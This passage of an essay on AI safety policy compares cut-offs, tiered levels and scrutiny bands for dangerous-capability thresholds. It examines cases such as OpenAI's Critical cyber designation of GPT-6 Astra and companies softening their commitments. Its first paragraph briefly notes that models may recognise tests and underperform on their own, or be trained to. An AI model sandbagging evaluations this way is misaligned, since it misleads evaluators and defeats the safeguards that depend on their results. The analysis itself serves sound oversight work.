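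The disadvantages of a cut-off come from treating models on either side of it as different in kind. A model with a true completion rate of 7% has about an even chance of completing the attack at least once in ten trials, so its result is weak evidence of how it differs from a model that fell on the other side. A cut-off also gives companies a reason to stay just below it, by testing with weak software or training a model to do badly on the test. Some models recognise when they are being tested and might underperform on their own. A cut-off also becomes less useful as technology advances. No model had completed the network attack before 2026, but once every leading model can, the test will no longer show which ones need the strictest controls.

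Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the completed attack as the lowest of several levels. Higher levels would cover finding unknown software flaws without human help and breaking into well-defended targets from start to finish. With several levels, each line matters less because crossing it brings only somewhat stricter safeguards, and companies gain less from staying below it. But people have more lines to define and argue about.

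A band adds a zone of extra scrutiny below the cut-off. Suppose a company may not allow a time horizon above 16 hours without strong safeguards. METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, so a cautious company would start acting at 8 hours. If models can double their horizon between tests, the company would start at 4 hours. Between 4 and 16 hours, it would have to run more trials and bring in outside testers.

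Claude Opus 4.6 falls in this band at 12 hours, 9 hours or 7 hours 11 minutes. A single threshold at 10 hours would have classified it differently at 12 hours than at the two lower figures. The band still has edges, but a mistake at the lower one leads to some extra testing, not a dangerous release. Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety when the harm is larger or harder to reverse.

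British nuclear regulation also uses a band. Between its upper and lower limits, operators have to reduce the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Operators therefore still have a reason to improve once they are below the upper limit, although critics find "grossly disproportionate" vague.

### Acting when a company can't rule out danger

Companies sometimes apply safeguards before they have proof of danger. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology, although it said it did not have definitive evidence.

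The clearest recent case is GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026), and two days later it began a limited release.

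One version of the Critical level requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. Demonstrating this fully could take a long time, and if stricter controls depended on it, the model would remain under weaker ones until then. OpenAI acted while still in doubt, introducing stricter controls more than three weeks before it made the designation.

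But "cannot rule out" is a usable threshold only if the company says what evidence would rule the danger out. Otherwise the company can decide for each model whether its doubts are serious enough to mention. It could also apply the label to every new model, and the label would then not distinguish the more dangerous ones. A requirement such as 72 failed attempts at a fixed budget would specify the evidence needed for one test, though not for an ability as broad as the Critical level describes.

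The designation also didn't prevent a release. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI committed to halting development at Critical levels if it lacked adequate safeguards. The framework gives no measurable standard for adequacy, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether Astra's safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic's current policy, from April 2026, puts the burden of proof on the developer. According to Anterola and colleagues, the developer has to give "a compelling argument" that a model does not significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm from individuals or small teams. The policy no longer specifies which tests would settle this, so the judgment is made in the report on each model. In the report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that many models already cross its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons if the wording is read literally.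 It said this reading missed the risks it was concerned about and that it would probably revise the text.

A company may have good reasons to rewrite a badly worded threshold, but it can also rewrite one simply because it is inconvenient. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored included a commitment to pause training if safeguards fell short. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that had become weaker without a clear explanation. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable correction from a weakened commitment unless companies publish each change and the reasons for it.
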